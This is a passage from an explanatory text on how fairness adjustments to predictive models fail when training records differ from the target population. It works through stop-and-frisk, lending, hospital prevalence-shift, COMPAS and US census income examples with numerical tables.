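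An institution needs some outcomes to check whether its score meets the condition or whether the finished rule is fair. Under the guarantee of Woodworth and colleagues, it would need about 100,000 labelled records to tell a perfectly fair rule from one with a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence, if the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population. A practical test would often need fewer. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tries to reduce the number of labelled records needed by combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Statisticians had already used such combinations to estimate a model's overall error rate or ROC curve, but rarely to compare groups.

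## Police stops: adjusting on people a past policy selected

A calibrated score can stand in for missing outcomes if its data come from people like those the adjusted rule will apply to. In policing and lending the data often don't, because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed. Police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying a weapon only if an officer stops them, and a court learns whether a defendant would flee only if a judge releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selectively observed, or selective labels.

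Kallus and Zhou studied how this selection affects fairness adjustments, using records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York programme that let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion of a crime, question them and sometimes search them. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Officers had to file a report on the person, the place and the reasons for each stop, so the records are detailed, but they include only people the police stopped. Kallus and Zhou asked what would happen if the city used these records to fit a fair rule for choosing whom to search, then applied the rule to all New Yorkers.

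### How past screening distorts a threshold

The problem is easier to see with loans. Suppose two identical groups, a and b, each have 300 applicants. In each group, 100 people have a score of 0.9, 100 have 0.6 and 100 have 0.3. The score is calibrated, so 90, 60 and 30 of them would repay, respectively. In the past, the lender approved everyone in group a. In group b, it approved everyone with a score of 0.9 but only a random one in five of the others.

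The lender now wants equal opportunity, so it sets a threshold for each group using the records of approved borrowers. In group a, accepting scores of 0.6 and up includes 150 of the 180 recorded repayers, or 83%. In group b, the records contain only 108 repayers, and 90 of them have a score of 0.9, so accepting only that score also includes 83%. The rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity on these records.

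Among all applicants, however, the rule accepts 90 of group b's 180 repayers, or 50%, compared with 83% in group a. A single cutoff of 0.6 would have treated the two groups identically. That cutoff looks too generous to group b in the records, where it accepts 102 of the group's 108 repayers, so the adjustment corrects for an advantage that group b does not have.

Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains in the target population residual unfairness. For a group with threshold θ, let Δ(θ) be its true positive rate in the target population minus its true positive rate in the records. Their Proposition 1 states that for any rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the records,

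gap between a and b in the target population = Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b)

The two rates in the records are equal by design, so they cancel. In the example, Δ_a is 0 and Δ_b is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, which gives a gap of 0.33 in favour of group a. The finished rule is therefore fair exactly when the true positive rate in the records is off by the same amount for each group.

Kallus and Zhou argue that the records misstate the share of repayers a threshold accepts by different amounts for each group when there is "disparate benefit of the doubt". A lender gives a group the benefit of the doubt when it approves members who look risky, so its records include many low-scoring people who repaid. If it does this for group a but approves only the safest-looking people from group b, the recorded repayers in group b have unusually high scores. Almost any threshold then seems to accept many of them, so the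 adjustment sets group b's threshold too high.

The strongest version of the condition requires recorded repayers to score lower than repayers in general in group a, and higher in group b. Kallus and Zhou think this will be rare, because a sensible lender favours high scores in both groups. A weaker version is enough. If, over some range of thresholds, the true positive rate always falls more in group b than in group a when we move from the records to the population, every rule with thresholds in that range disadvantages group b.

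This can happen even if the past lender was not prejudiced. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the lender approved each person with a probability equal to their real chance of repaying. The disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Every rule that equalised true positive rates on the records, at any level from 58% to 95%, still disadvantaged that group in the full pool.

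Which group is treated unfairly depends on the criterion used for screening. Kallus and Zhou took real records of approved credit card holders and deleted the tenth with the lowest incomes. Over a wide range of thresholds, rules adjusted on the remaining records were unfair to people below the median age of about 32. When they instead deleted the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, the rules were unfair to the older half.

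The standard adjustment correctly handles one kind of discrimination, in which selection depends on the protected attribute alone. Suppose the lender had approved one in five people in group b at random, whatever their score. The records would then hold 18, 12 and 6 repayers, in the same proportions as the full pool, and a cutoff of 0.6 would accept 83% of them. Kallus and Zhou prove that under this kind of selection the gap in the records equals the gap in the target population. They expect such selection to be rare, since screening usually works through features that differ between groups, such as neighbourhood or income.

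### Reweighting the records

The remedy is to count each labelled record as many times as it takes to represent similar people in the target population. This requires a second set of data with the features and protected attributes of the target population, but not its outcomes. A lender has such data if it kept its rejected applications and knows each applicant's group. For group b in the example, the weight at each score is the number of applicants divided by the number approved:

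| Score | Applicants | Approved | Approved and repaid | Weight | Weighted repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 30 |

Accepting only scores of 0.9 now covers 90 of 180 weighted repayers, which is the correct 50%. Without seeing any rejected applicant's outcome, the lender can tell that it has to lower group b's cutoff to 0.6, where the rate is 150/180, the same as in group a.

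In general, the weight for a person with features x in group a is

w(x, a) = P(in the target population | x, a) / P(in the records | x, a)

and the estimated true positive rate is the total weight of the recorded repayers whom the rule accepts, divided by the total weight of all recorded repayers in the group. Multiplying every weight in a group by the same number changes nothing, so it is enough to know how common each kind of person is in the target population relative to the records.

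Large weights make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the data. If 14 of the 20 approved people with a score of 0.6 had repaid instead of 12, the estimate would have been 47%. Researchers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but pulls it towards the unweighted one. With a cap of 3, the example gives 63%, between the true 50% and the misleading 83%.

### The stop records

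In the New York study, Kallus and Zhou used stops in which officers suspected someone of criminal possession of a weapon. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to predict whether a search would find no weapon. Its inputs included the police precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. The positive outcome is innocence and the favourable decision is to leave the person alone, so equal opportunity requires officers to target the same share of innocent people in every group. The five groups were Black, Black Hispanic, white Hispanic, white and other.

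They weighted the two kinds of error 25 to 1. The resulting error rates make sense only if one missed weapon counts as much as 25 innocent people targeted, because the opposite weighting would have led to hardly any searches.

The city has no records of people officers chose not to stop, so Kallus and Zhou had no equivalent of rejected applications to compare with. They used New York's residents as the target population and estimated from census survey data how many people of each race lived in each precinct. They weighted each stop record by the share of residents with that race and precinct, divided by the share of stops with that race and precinct, and capped the weights at 10.

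On the stop records, the equal-opportunity rule wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every group. The equalized-odds rule wrongly targeted 14% of innocent people and missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group. The estimates for the city were different:

| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalized odds |
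|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White | 11% | 15% | 22% |

Under equal opportunity, an innocent white Hispanic person was almost twice as likely to be targeted as an innocent white person. Equalized odds narrowed this gap because it requires more random decisions and so relies less on the features. But under equalized odds the rule also missed white weapon carriers most often, so both kinds of error favoured white people. The groups that the police had stopped disproportionately in the past fared worse under both rules.

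The weights correct only for race and precinct, so the city estimates rest on a strong assumption. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each combination of the two, city residents resemble the people in the stop records in every other way, including the reasons they give for suspicion. But an officer has to have a reason to make a stop, and most residents on most days give none. In effect, the estimates describe a city in which everybody behaves as suspiciously as the people whom officers stopped, so they do not show the share of innocent New Yorkers whom the rule would really target. They support a narrower conclusion, that correcting for race and precinct alone is enough to undo the equality in the stop records.

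Kallus and Zhou note that some recorded reasons may be proxies for race. The judge in *Floyd v. City of New York*, the 2013 case about the programme, raised this concern about reasons such as "furtive movement".

### What the records cannot confirm

Reweighting works only if every kind of person in the target population appears in the records. If the lender had approved nobody in group b with a score of 0.3, no weight could account for those people, and the estimate for a cutoff of 0.9 would be 90/150, or 60%, instead of 50%. A lender that has its rejected applications can check them for kinds of people it never approved.

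Weighting also requires selection to be independent of the outcome among people with the same recorded features and group. No amount of data on approved borrowers and rejected applications can confirm this. Suppose that 100 applicants in group b have a score of 0.6 and that 60 of them would repay. If loan officers interviewed them and approved the 20 who seemed most reliable, and 18 of those repaid, the weights would turn the 18 into 90 repayers, and the records would look normal. Applicants also affect selection, because those with good credit may take a loan elsewhere.

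A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. The bank had declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, so their repayments are missing from the data. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines an earlier attempt to correct for the missing repayments, a practice the industry calls reject inference, and concludes that the data do not identify the bias the correction was meant to remove.

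Police officers act on much that they never record. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that, as a result, a model can become more favourable to Black people as officers become more biased against them, an effect the paper calls bias reversal. Suppose officers search white people only when something about their behaviour looks wrong. A model trained on the results of these searches will overestimate how many white people in general carry contraband, because the records leave out that behaviour. If officers search Black people on much weaker grounds, the Black people in the records are closer to the general Black population, so the model overestimates their risk less.

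They tested it on stop records from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, fewer Black people landed in the top half of predicted risk. More landed there when the model instead predicted whom officers would search, or counted everyone officers didn't search as carrying nothing.

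This result is compatible with Kallus and Zhou's, although the two seem opposed. Rambachan and Roth made no fairness adjustment. They looked only at how predictions change as officers become more biased, and didn't claim that any of the models was fair. Kallus and Zhou assumed that the score was right and showed that the thresholds could still be wrong. Their assumption depends on whether the recorded features capture what officers acted on. They gave their model the stated reasons for suspicion, which Rambachan and Roth withheld from theirs. If officers also acted on things that neither model includes, the score is wrong by different amounts in different groups, and reweighting by race and precinct can't correct it.

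Small unrecorded differences between encounters can weaken evidence of discrimination. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, used the 2003–2013 stop records to ask whether officers used more force against Black and Hispanic people than they would have used against white people in the same encounters. They assumed, in line with earlier estimates, that about a third of the encounters that could lead to a stop would do so only if the civilian was Black or Hispanic. Under that assumption, the evidence of discrimination became statistically insignificant if officers in the same area and circumstances could have a 50% chance of meeting a minority civilian in one encounter and a 57% chance in another. Census data suggested that differences of this size were possible in the places where 77% of the encounters happened. They stress that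 this fragility is not evidence that discrimination is absent.

They also point out that the census records where people live, which is a poor guide to who is on the street in a business district or a subway station. The same problem affects Kallus and Zhou's target population, because a rule for choosing whom to search would be applied to the people officers meet, not to a random sample of residents.

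Some stops leave no record. After the 2013 ruling, stops fell from more than 500,000 in 2012 to about 45,000 in 2014. Officers recorded 25,386 stops in 2024, nearly nine in ten of them of Black or Latino people, according to Venkat (2025), in *NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024*, but the real number is higher. The NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's 32nd Report* (2026), from the court-appointed overseer of these stops, found that officers failed to file reports for 18% of the audited stops in the last quarter of 2025. The Monitor's body-camera audits for 2025 found no report for 26% of stops. Because the audited videos did not match the citywide mix of encounters, the Monitor's team reweighted them, much as Kallus and Zhou reweighted stops. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, put the total at almost 10,000 unreported stops in 2025. A fairness adjustment fitted on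 the filed reports would miss these people too, and nobody knows whether they resemble the others.

### Ranges and experiments

Someone who trusts neither condition can still calculate the range of possible results. In the example, the lender rejected 160 people in group b. If none of them would have repaid, a cutoff of 0.9 accepts 90 of 108 repayers, or 83%. If all of them would have, it accepts 90 of 268, or 34%. The unweighted estimate is therefore the top of the range, because using it means assuming that the lender never rejected anyone who would have repaid.

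Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply similar reasoning to the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If selection depends only on recorded features and every kind of person has some chance of selection, the data determine the trade-off exactly, and a weighting method can estimate it. Without these assumptions, the data determine only a range, which they work out for rules judged by their error rates and by demographic parity.

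A range is sometimes enough to show that the existing rule falls short of the best possible trade-off between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing outcomes are. In those cases, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. This matters in US employment law, where a practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data.

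The other option is to collect some of the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender can't detect an unfair rule by measuring equal opportunity only among the people that rule accepts. Every repayer the lender observes is someone it accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the gap between groups is always zero, however unfair the rule is.

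Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants gain a point on a ten-point credit score when they repay and lose one when they default. Three methods with fairness constraints, all using outcomes only for accepted applicants, left gaps in true positive rates of 0.30 to 0.41, and a method that ignored fairness left a gap of 0.38. The researchers' method predicts the missing outcomes, weights the accepted applicants to resemble the rejected ones, and encourages the lender to accept some doubtful applicants to improve the predictions. It left a gap of 0.03, but the lender's simulated reward was about a quarter lower.

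The method relies on every applicant having some chance of acceptance. A variant that refused anyone with less than a 25% chance still kept the gap at 0.05. A real lender could get the same information by making some loans it expects to lose money on. The police can't lawfully do the equivalent, because they need reasonable suspicion to stop anyone.

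## Disease rates that change within groups

In New York, officers' choices made the people in the stop records differ from the city's residents. Records can also mislead without any selection, when conditions change after someone fits the adjustment. Asiaee and Aryan describe a hospital that uses a model to predict who has a disease. Its developers trained it on 2019 data and adjusted it to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one demographic group and no more common in another. The hospital knows the new patients' features and groups, but not yet which of them are ill.

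To work out what happens to the adjustment, Asiaee and Aryan assume a separate prevalence shift inside each group. The share of ill people may change by a different amount in each, but the symptoms and test results of ill members, and of healthy ones, stay as they were in 2019. With X for the features, Y for the outcome and A for the group,

Within each group, the distribution of features given disease status, P(X | Y = y, A = a), is the same in the source and target populations, but the disease rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), may differ.

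Reweighting people by their features, as for the stop records, would give wrong results here because it assumes that someone with a given cough is as likely to be ill as before. During an outbreak, someone with the same cough is more likely to be ill.

### One rule, two disease rates

Suppose the hospital offers a place in a treatment programme to everyone whose score is above a threshold. The people it accepts are either ill people it correctly identified or healthy people it mistook for ill. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of the group that is ill, then

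acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

At first, both groups have a prevalence of 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Both acceptance rates are therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Then the prevalence in group a rises to 0.7:

| Per 1,000 people | Group a before, group b throughout | Group a after |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 700 |
| Ill and accepted | 400 | 560 |
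| Healthy and accepted | 100 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Share of accepted people who are ill | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Equalized odds still holds. The decision depends only on a person's features and group, and ill members of group a have the same mix of features as before, so the hospital accepts the same share of them. Equal opportunity holds for the same reason. If the rule was unfair to begin with, the gap in error rates also stays the same size.

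Demographic parity fails, because the hospital now accepts 62% of group a and 50% of group b. Predictive parity fails too. Written in odds, Chouldechova's formula becomes

odds that an accepted person is ill = odds of illness in the group × TPR/FPR

The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 4 in both groups. In group a, the odds of illness have risen from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, so the odds that an accepted person is ill rise from 4 to 9.3, a probability of 0.90.

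### When parity survives

Asiaee and Aryan prove that demographic parity can hold both before and after such a shift only in special cases. The acceptance rate can be written as FPR + π × (TPR − FPR), so when prevalence changes, the acceptance rate changes by that amount times (TPR − FPR). If the two groups had equal acceptance rates before and still have them after, both rates must have moved equally:

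change in π for group a × (TPR − FPR for group a) = change in π for group b × (TPR − FPR for group b)

A useless model, with TPR equal to FPR in both groups, meets this condition. Otherwise the change in prevalence multiplied by TPR − FPR has to be the same in both groups. In the example TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, so the prevalence in group b would also have to rise by 20 points. If TPR − FPR were only 0.4 in group b, the prevalence there would have to rise by 30 points.

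A similar result has been proved for predictive parity. The condition is nonlinear, but it is equivalent to both groups' odds of illness changing by the same factor. In this example the factor is 7/3, so a group that started at a prevalence of 0.20 would have to reach 0.37, and nothing about an outbreak makes that likely.

The example could start with both equalized odds and demographic parity only because the prevalences were equal. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that both criteria can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the decisions are no better than random. They note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because it needs no outcomes. They recommend comparing the groups' prevalences before enforcing it, but that comparison requires outcomes or a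 way to estimate them.

A change in the mix of groups is much less of a problem. If group a grows from half of the patients to 70% and nothing changes inside either group, the rates within each group and all four criteria stay the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this to define demographic parity. A rule satisfies it exactly when its overall acceptance rate is the same for every mix of groups. After the outbreak, the hospital's overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.62 depending on the mix, and the width of that range, 0.12, is the demographic parity gap. The paper's guarantee for demographic parity covers every mix of groups, but not a disease that becomes more common within one of them.

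### Estimating the new disease rate

For demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose TAP-GPPS, an algorithm that refits the rule to the target population without target outcomes. It first needs each group's new prevalence.

One estimator solves the acceptance-rate formula for π:

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The hospital uses 2019 patients who were not in the model's training data to calculate the share of ill people in group a whom the rule accepts (0.80) and the share of healthy people it accepts (0.20). It assumes that both shares still apply to the new patients. It then runs the unchanged rule on 1,000 new patients from group a, and the rule accepts 620. The estimated disease rate is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70. For group b, the same steps give (0.50 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.50.

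Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this to any number of outcomes and proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the samples grow. Epidemiologists had used a version of the method in 1966. It works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as the model can tell the outcomes apart. If TPR equals FPR, the formula divides by zero. If TPR is 0.5 and FPR is 0.4, an error of one percentage point in the measured acceptance rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the prevalence.

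Averaging the scores, which was enough to count repayers when source and target were the same population, doesn't work here. Suppose the hospital's score takes four values and the threshold is 0.5:

| Score from 2019 | Share of ill people | Share of healthy people | Share of group a's new patients | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.82 |
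| 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.54 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.185 | 0.19 |

The average 2019 score of group a's new patients is 0.58, which is too low because the scores are still based on half of the group being ill. Asiaee and Aryan's other estimator starts from this average, corrects every score as if the prevalence were 0.58, and averages again, which gives 0.63. The next round gives 0.66, and the estimates settle at 0.70. This estimator uses more of the information in the scores, but it requires that they were calibrated in 2019.

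### Correcting the scores and resetting the thresholds

The correction is Bayes' rule applied within each group:

new odds = old odds × (odds of illness now) / (odds of illness in 2019)

In group a the factor is 7/3. Someone with a score of 0.67 had odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying by the factor gives odds of 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.82.

In the third row of the table, members of group a with a 2019 score of 0.33 are now more likely to be ill than not, so the most accurate rule would accept them. If the hospital accepted them, its true positive rate in group a would rise to 0.95 and its false positive rate to 0.50, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 in group b. Equalized odds therefore still holds after an outbreak only if the hospital keeps its old thresholds.

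Hospitals have good reasons to update their decision thresholds when disease rates change. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and varied how common each diagnosis was. Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Correcting the scores with an estimate of the new prevalence cut the average penalty for errors by 25%. They did not compare demographic groups, but a hospital that made this correction separately for each group would give up equalized odds.

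For demographic parity, TAP-GPPS tests a series of common acceptance rates. For each rate, it finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate among the new patients, then estimates the total error from the source error rates and the new prevalences. It keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error. In the example, the best common rate is 0.62. Group a's decisions stay the same, and the hospital accepts another 120 people per 1,000 from group b, chosen at random from those with a score of 0.33. Forty of the 120 are ill. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. The true positive rate is now 0.88 in group b and 0.80 in group a, so equalized odds no longer holds.

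The result is worse if the programme has room for only half of the patients. Parity then requires an acceptance rate of 0.50 in both groups, so the hospital has to turn away people from the group in which the disease has spread. It would miss about 240 of the 700 ill people there instead of 140.

The correction multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number, so it leaves the ranking within the group unchanged. A given acceptance rate therefore selects the same people with or without the correction, and the hospital can equalise acceptance rates by counting how many people it accepts from each group. The correction helps only with choosing the common rate. Every rate from 0.50 to 0.62 would look equally accurate under the 2019 scores, but the corrected scores show that 0.62 is best.

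TAP-GPPS therefore replaces the missing outcomes with old error rates and an assumption, but the hospital still needs to know each new patient's protected group to estimate the prevalences and then to apply the right threshold.

### Tests on resampled data

Asiaee and Aryan first used artificial data, with two features that follow bell curves and prevalences of 0.3 and 0.5 that switch to 0.5 and 0.3. Here the equalized-odds gap is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates:

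| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds, no correction | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS, first estimator | 0.811 | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| TAP-GPPS, repeated averaging | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| Thresholds tuned with target outcomes | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

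The correction reduced the demographic parity gap by 0.003 more than new thresholds alone did, far less than the variation between runs (about 0.015). Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge that most of the benefit comes from the thresholds. All the methods that restored demographic parity also moved further from equalized odds and predictive parity, and lost about two points of accuracy.

Nobody had adjusted the model in the first row for demographic parity, so that row does not show a fairness adjustment losing its effect. Because the model's error rates were nearly equal in the two groups, it probably had a gap of about the same size in favour of the other group before the switch.

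In a separate run over many shifts, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic parity gap ranged from almost zero to over 0.2, close to what the formula predicts. About 500 new patients per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05.

The second test used the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute and a high income as the positive outcome:

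| Share with high incomes in the two groups | Accuracy, unchanged | Gap, unchanged | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS | Gap, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.846 | 0.189 | 0.821 | 0.013 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.149 | 0.850 | 0.004 |
| 0.08 and 0.45 | not given | 0.216 | 0.806 | 0.006 |

The gaps nearly disappear, and accuracy falls more when the groups' prevalences are further apart. In the second row, the demographic parity gap was 0.149, but a 5-point difference in prevalence could cause a gap of at most 0.05 if the model's error rates were equal for men and women. The error rates must therefore have differed between the sexes, and most of the gap did not come from the shift.

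Asiaee and Aryan created the three shifts by resampling, drawing more or fewer records from each combination of sex and income. Within each sex, this leaves the features of high earners and low earners unchanged by construction. The tests therefore show that the formulas and estimators work when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work on causality, suggest that prevalence shift fits cases where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift is more natural where the features cause the outcome. By that test, prevalence shift is a poor fit for income, since education and occupation affect income more than income affects them, and a doubtful fit for loans.

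### When the symptoms change too

The assumption doesn't always hold, even for diseases. In published studies, diagnostic tests tend to detect a larger share of ill people and clear a smaller share of healthy people where the disease is more common. One likely reason is that places with more disease also have more severe cases, which are easier to detect.

Suppose that in group a the prevalence rises to 0.7 as before, but the true positive rate also rises to 0.85 and the false positive rate to 0.25. Equalized odds now fails even though the thresholds haven't changed. The hospital accepts 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 67% of group a, and the estimator, which still uses the 2019 error rates, gives a prevalence of 0.78.

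The hospital can't detect this from the acceptance rate alone, because a prevalence of 0.78 would fully explain that rate. Finer scores allow a partial check. If only the prevalence has changed, the share of new patients at each score must be a weighted average of the 2019 shares for ill and healthy people, with the same weights at every score. A poor fit means that something else has changed, but a good fit doesn't prove that only the prevalence has. Moves between hospitals usually involve several kinds of change at once.

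### COMPAS and an apparent crime wave

Asiaee and Aryan list COMPAS and a US medical survey among their datasets but report no results for either. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, had already used both, testing on changes between real years instead of changes created by resampling. They also used a different criterion, proportional equality, which requires the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates to match the ratio of their true prevalences. In the hospital example, the ratio of prevalences after the outbreak is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The ratio of positive prediction rates is 1.24 under the unchanged rule and 1 under a rule adjusted for demographic parity, so the unchanged rule is closer. By this standard, the drift away from demographic parity is mostly desirable.

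Their method, CAPE, trains ten classifiers for each group, on samples in which the prevalence of the positive outcome is 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. It estimates the group's prevalence in the target population from unlabelled records, then picks the classifier whose share of positive predictions is closest to that estimate. Like TAP-GPPS, it needs the protected attribute but no target outcomes, though it also needs access to the training process.

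Biswas and Mukherjee trained on COMPAS defendants from 2013 and tested on those from 2014. Between those years, the recorded share who reoffended rose from 33% to 64% among white defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. CAPE estimated the new shares at 59% and 64%. An ordinary classifier trained for accuracy still predicted shares close to those of 2013, and missed the right ratio by 0.38, compared with 0.08 for CAPE. CAPE also had smaller gaps in both error rates.

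Proportional equality is a weak criterion by itself. One competing method came closest to the right ratio, missing it by 0.06, but it wrongly predicted that more than 90% of non-reoffenders in each group would reoffend. Biswas and Mukherjee therefore also measure how far each group's predicted share is from its true share.

They concede that the changes between years may involve more than prevalence. Most of the jump in COMPAS reoffending probably comes from a data error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had built its file of defendants followed for two years incorrectly. For people screened after 1 April 2014, who had less than two years of follow-up, it dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Everyone in the file from the last nine months of 2014 is therefore a reoffender. CAPE adapted to the jump and wrongly predicted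 reoffending for 46% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 13% for the ordinary classifier. An estimator that works from scores can't tell whether such a jump comes from more crime or from missing records.

By accident, the mistake also provides a test of the theory on real people. Barenstein removed the 998 extra reoffenders and recalculated ProPublica's figures for the original COMPAS ratings:

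| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were right | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The false positive rates are identical because the non-reoffenders are the same people. The false negative rates hardly changed because 62% of the extra reoffenders had a high-risk rating, compared with 63% of the others. ProPublica's finding concerned error rates, so it is unaffected. Northpointe based its defence on how often a high-risk rating was right, and those figures fall by 8 and 10 points. The rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's argument are also too high, but the corrected rates still differ enough for the argument to hold.

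## Income models moved between US states

In the hospital example, only the disease rates changed. Moving a model to a new place can change the mix of people, the share with a positive outcome and how people's characteristics relate to their outcomes, all at once. US census surveys ask the same questions in every state and record income, race and sex, so researchers can fit a fairness adjustment in one state and check it against real outcomes in the others.

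### A replacement for Adult

Several of the earlier experiments used the Adult census data, in which the outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to a 1994 survey and found that the $50,000 threshold makes it an odd test. About 24% of people earned more than that in 1994, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did, so a model that predicts a low income for nearly everyone in these two groups is usually right. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91% for Black people and 93% for women, whereas models usually do worse for disadvantaged groups. When the threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more than it did at $50,000.

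Their replacement uses the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. The replacement has five prediction tasks for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico, in each year from 2014 to 2018. The main task is again to predict who earns more than $50,000, this time among working people over 16.

The base model used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. Ding and colleagues adjusted it for demographic parity by race in three ways. LFR, applied before training, recodes the records to satisfy parity while keeping as much of the original information as possible. ExpGrad, applied during training, fits the model repeatedly with different penalties for errors and combines the results into a randomised rule that meets the criterion. For the third, they fitted the 2016 group thresholds after training.

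### Between states and between years

The adjustments' effects varied from state to state even when Ding and colleagues trained and tested them in the same state. LFR reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others.

The tests between states covered the unadjusted trees and the trees with group thresholds, but not LFR or ExpGrad. Each model was trained in one state and tested in the 49 others. The charts show that accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall in a new state, and that thresholds that achieved parity in the training state could violate it elsewhere. The same happened with equal opportunity and with the other four tasks, which include predicting employment and public health insurance coverage.

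An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in state 1 the thresholds give both groups the same rate of high-income predictions, 40%. To reach that rate in group b, the rule has to accept people in skilled trades as well as graduates:

| | Share of group in state 1 | Share of group in state 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, graduates | 40% | 50% | High income |
| Group a, everyone else | 60% | 50% | Low income |
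| Group b, graduates | 20% | 20% | High income |
| Group b, skilled trades | 20% | 10% | High income |
| Group b, everyone else | 60% | 70% | Low income |

In state 2, the same rule predicts a high income for 50% of group a and 30% of group b. Parity fails there even if graduates and tradespeople earn the same as in state 1.

Transfer over time was much steadier. Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity and equal opportunity gaps stayed essentially constant, both for the unadjusted trees and after each of the three adjustments.

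The two tests are not quite comparable. The time test pooled the whole country, so opposite changes in different states could cancel out, while the geographic test used one state at a time. The time test also covered only four years, with no recession. Ding and colleagues did not explain the difference in results and listed it as an open question.

They also compared fitting everything once for the whole country with fitting it separately in each state and adding up the results. The gap is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the share of Black people:

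| Method | Accuracy, one national fit | Gap, one national fit | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted trees | 81.7% | 17.7% | 82.8% | 16.9% |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6% | 79.4% | 14.0% |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3% | 80.2% | −0.6% |

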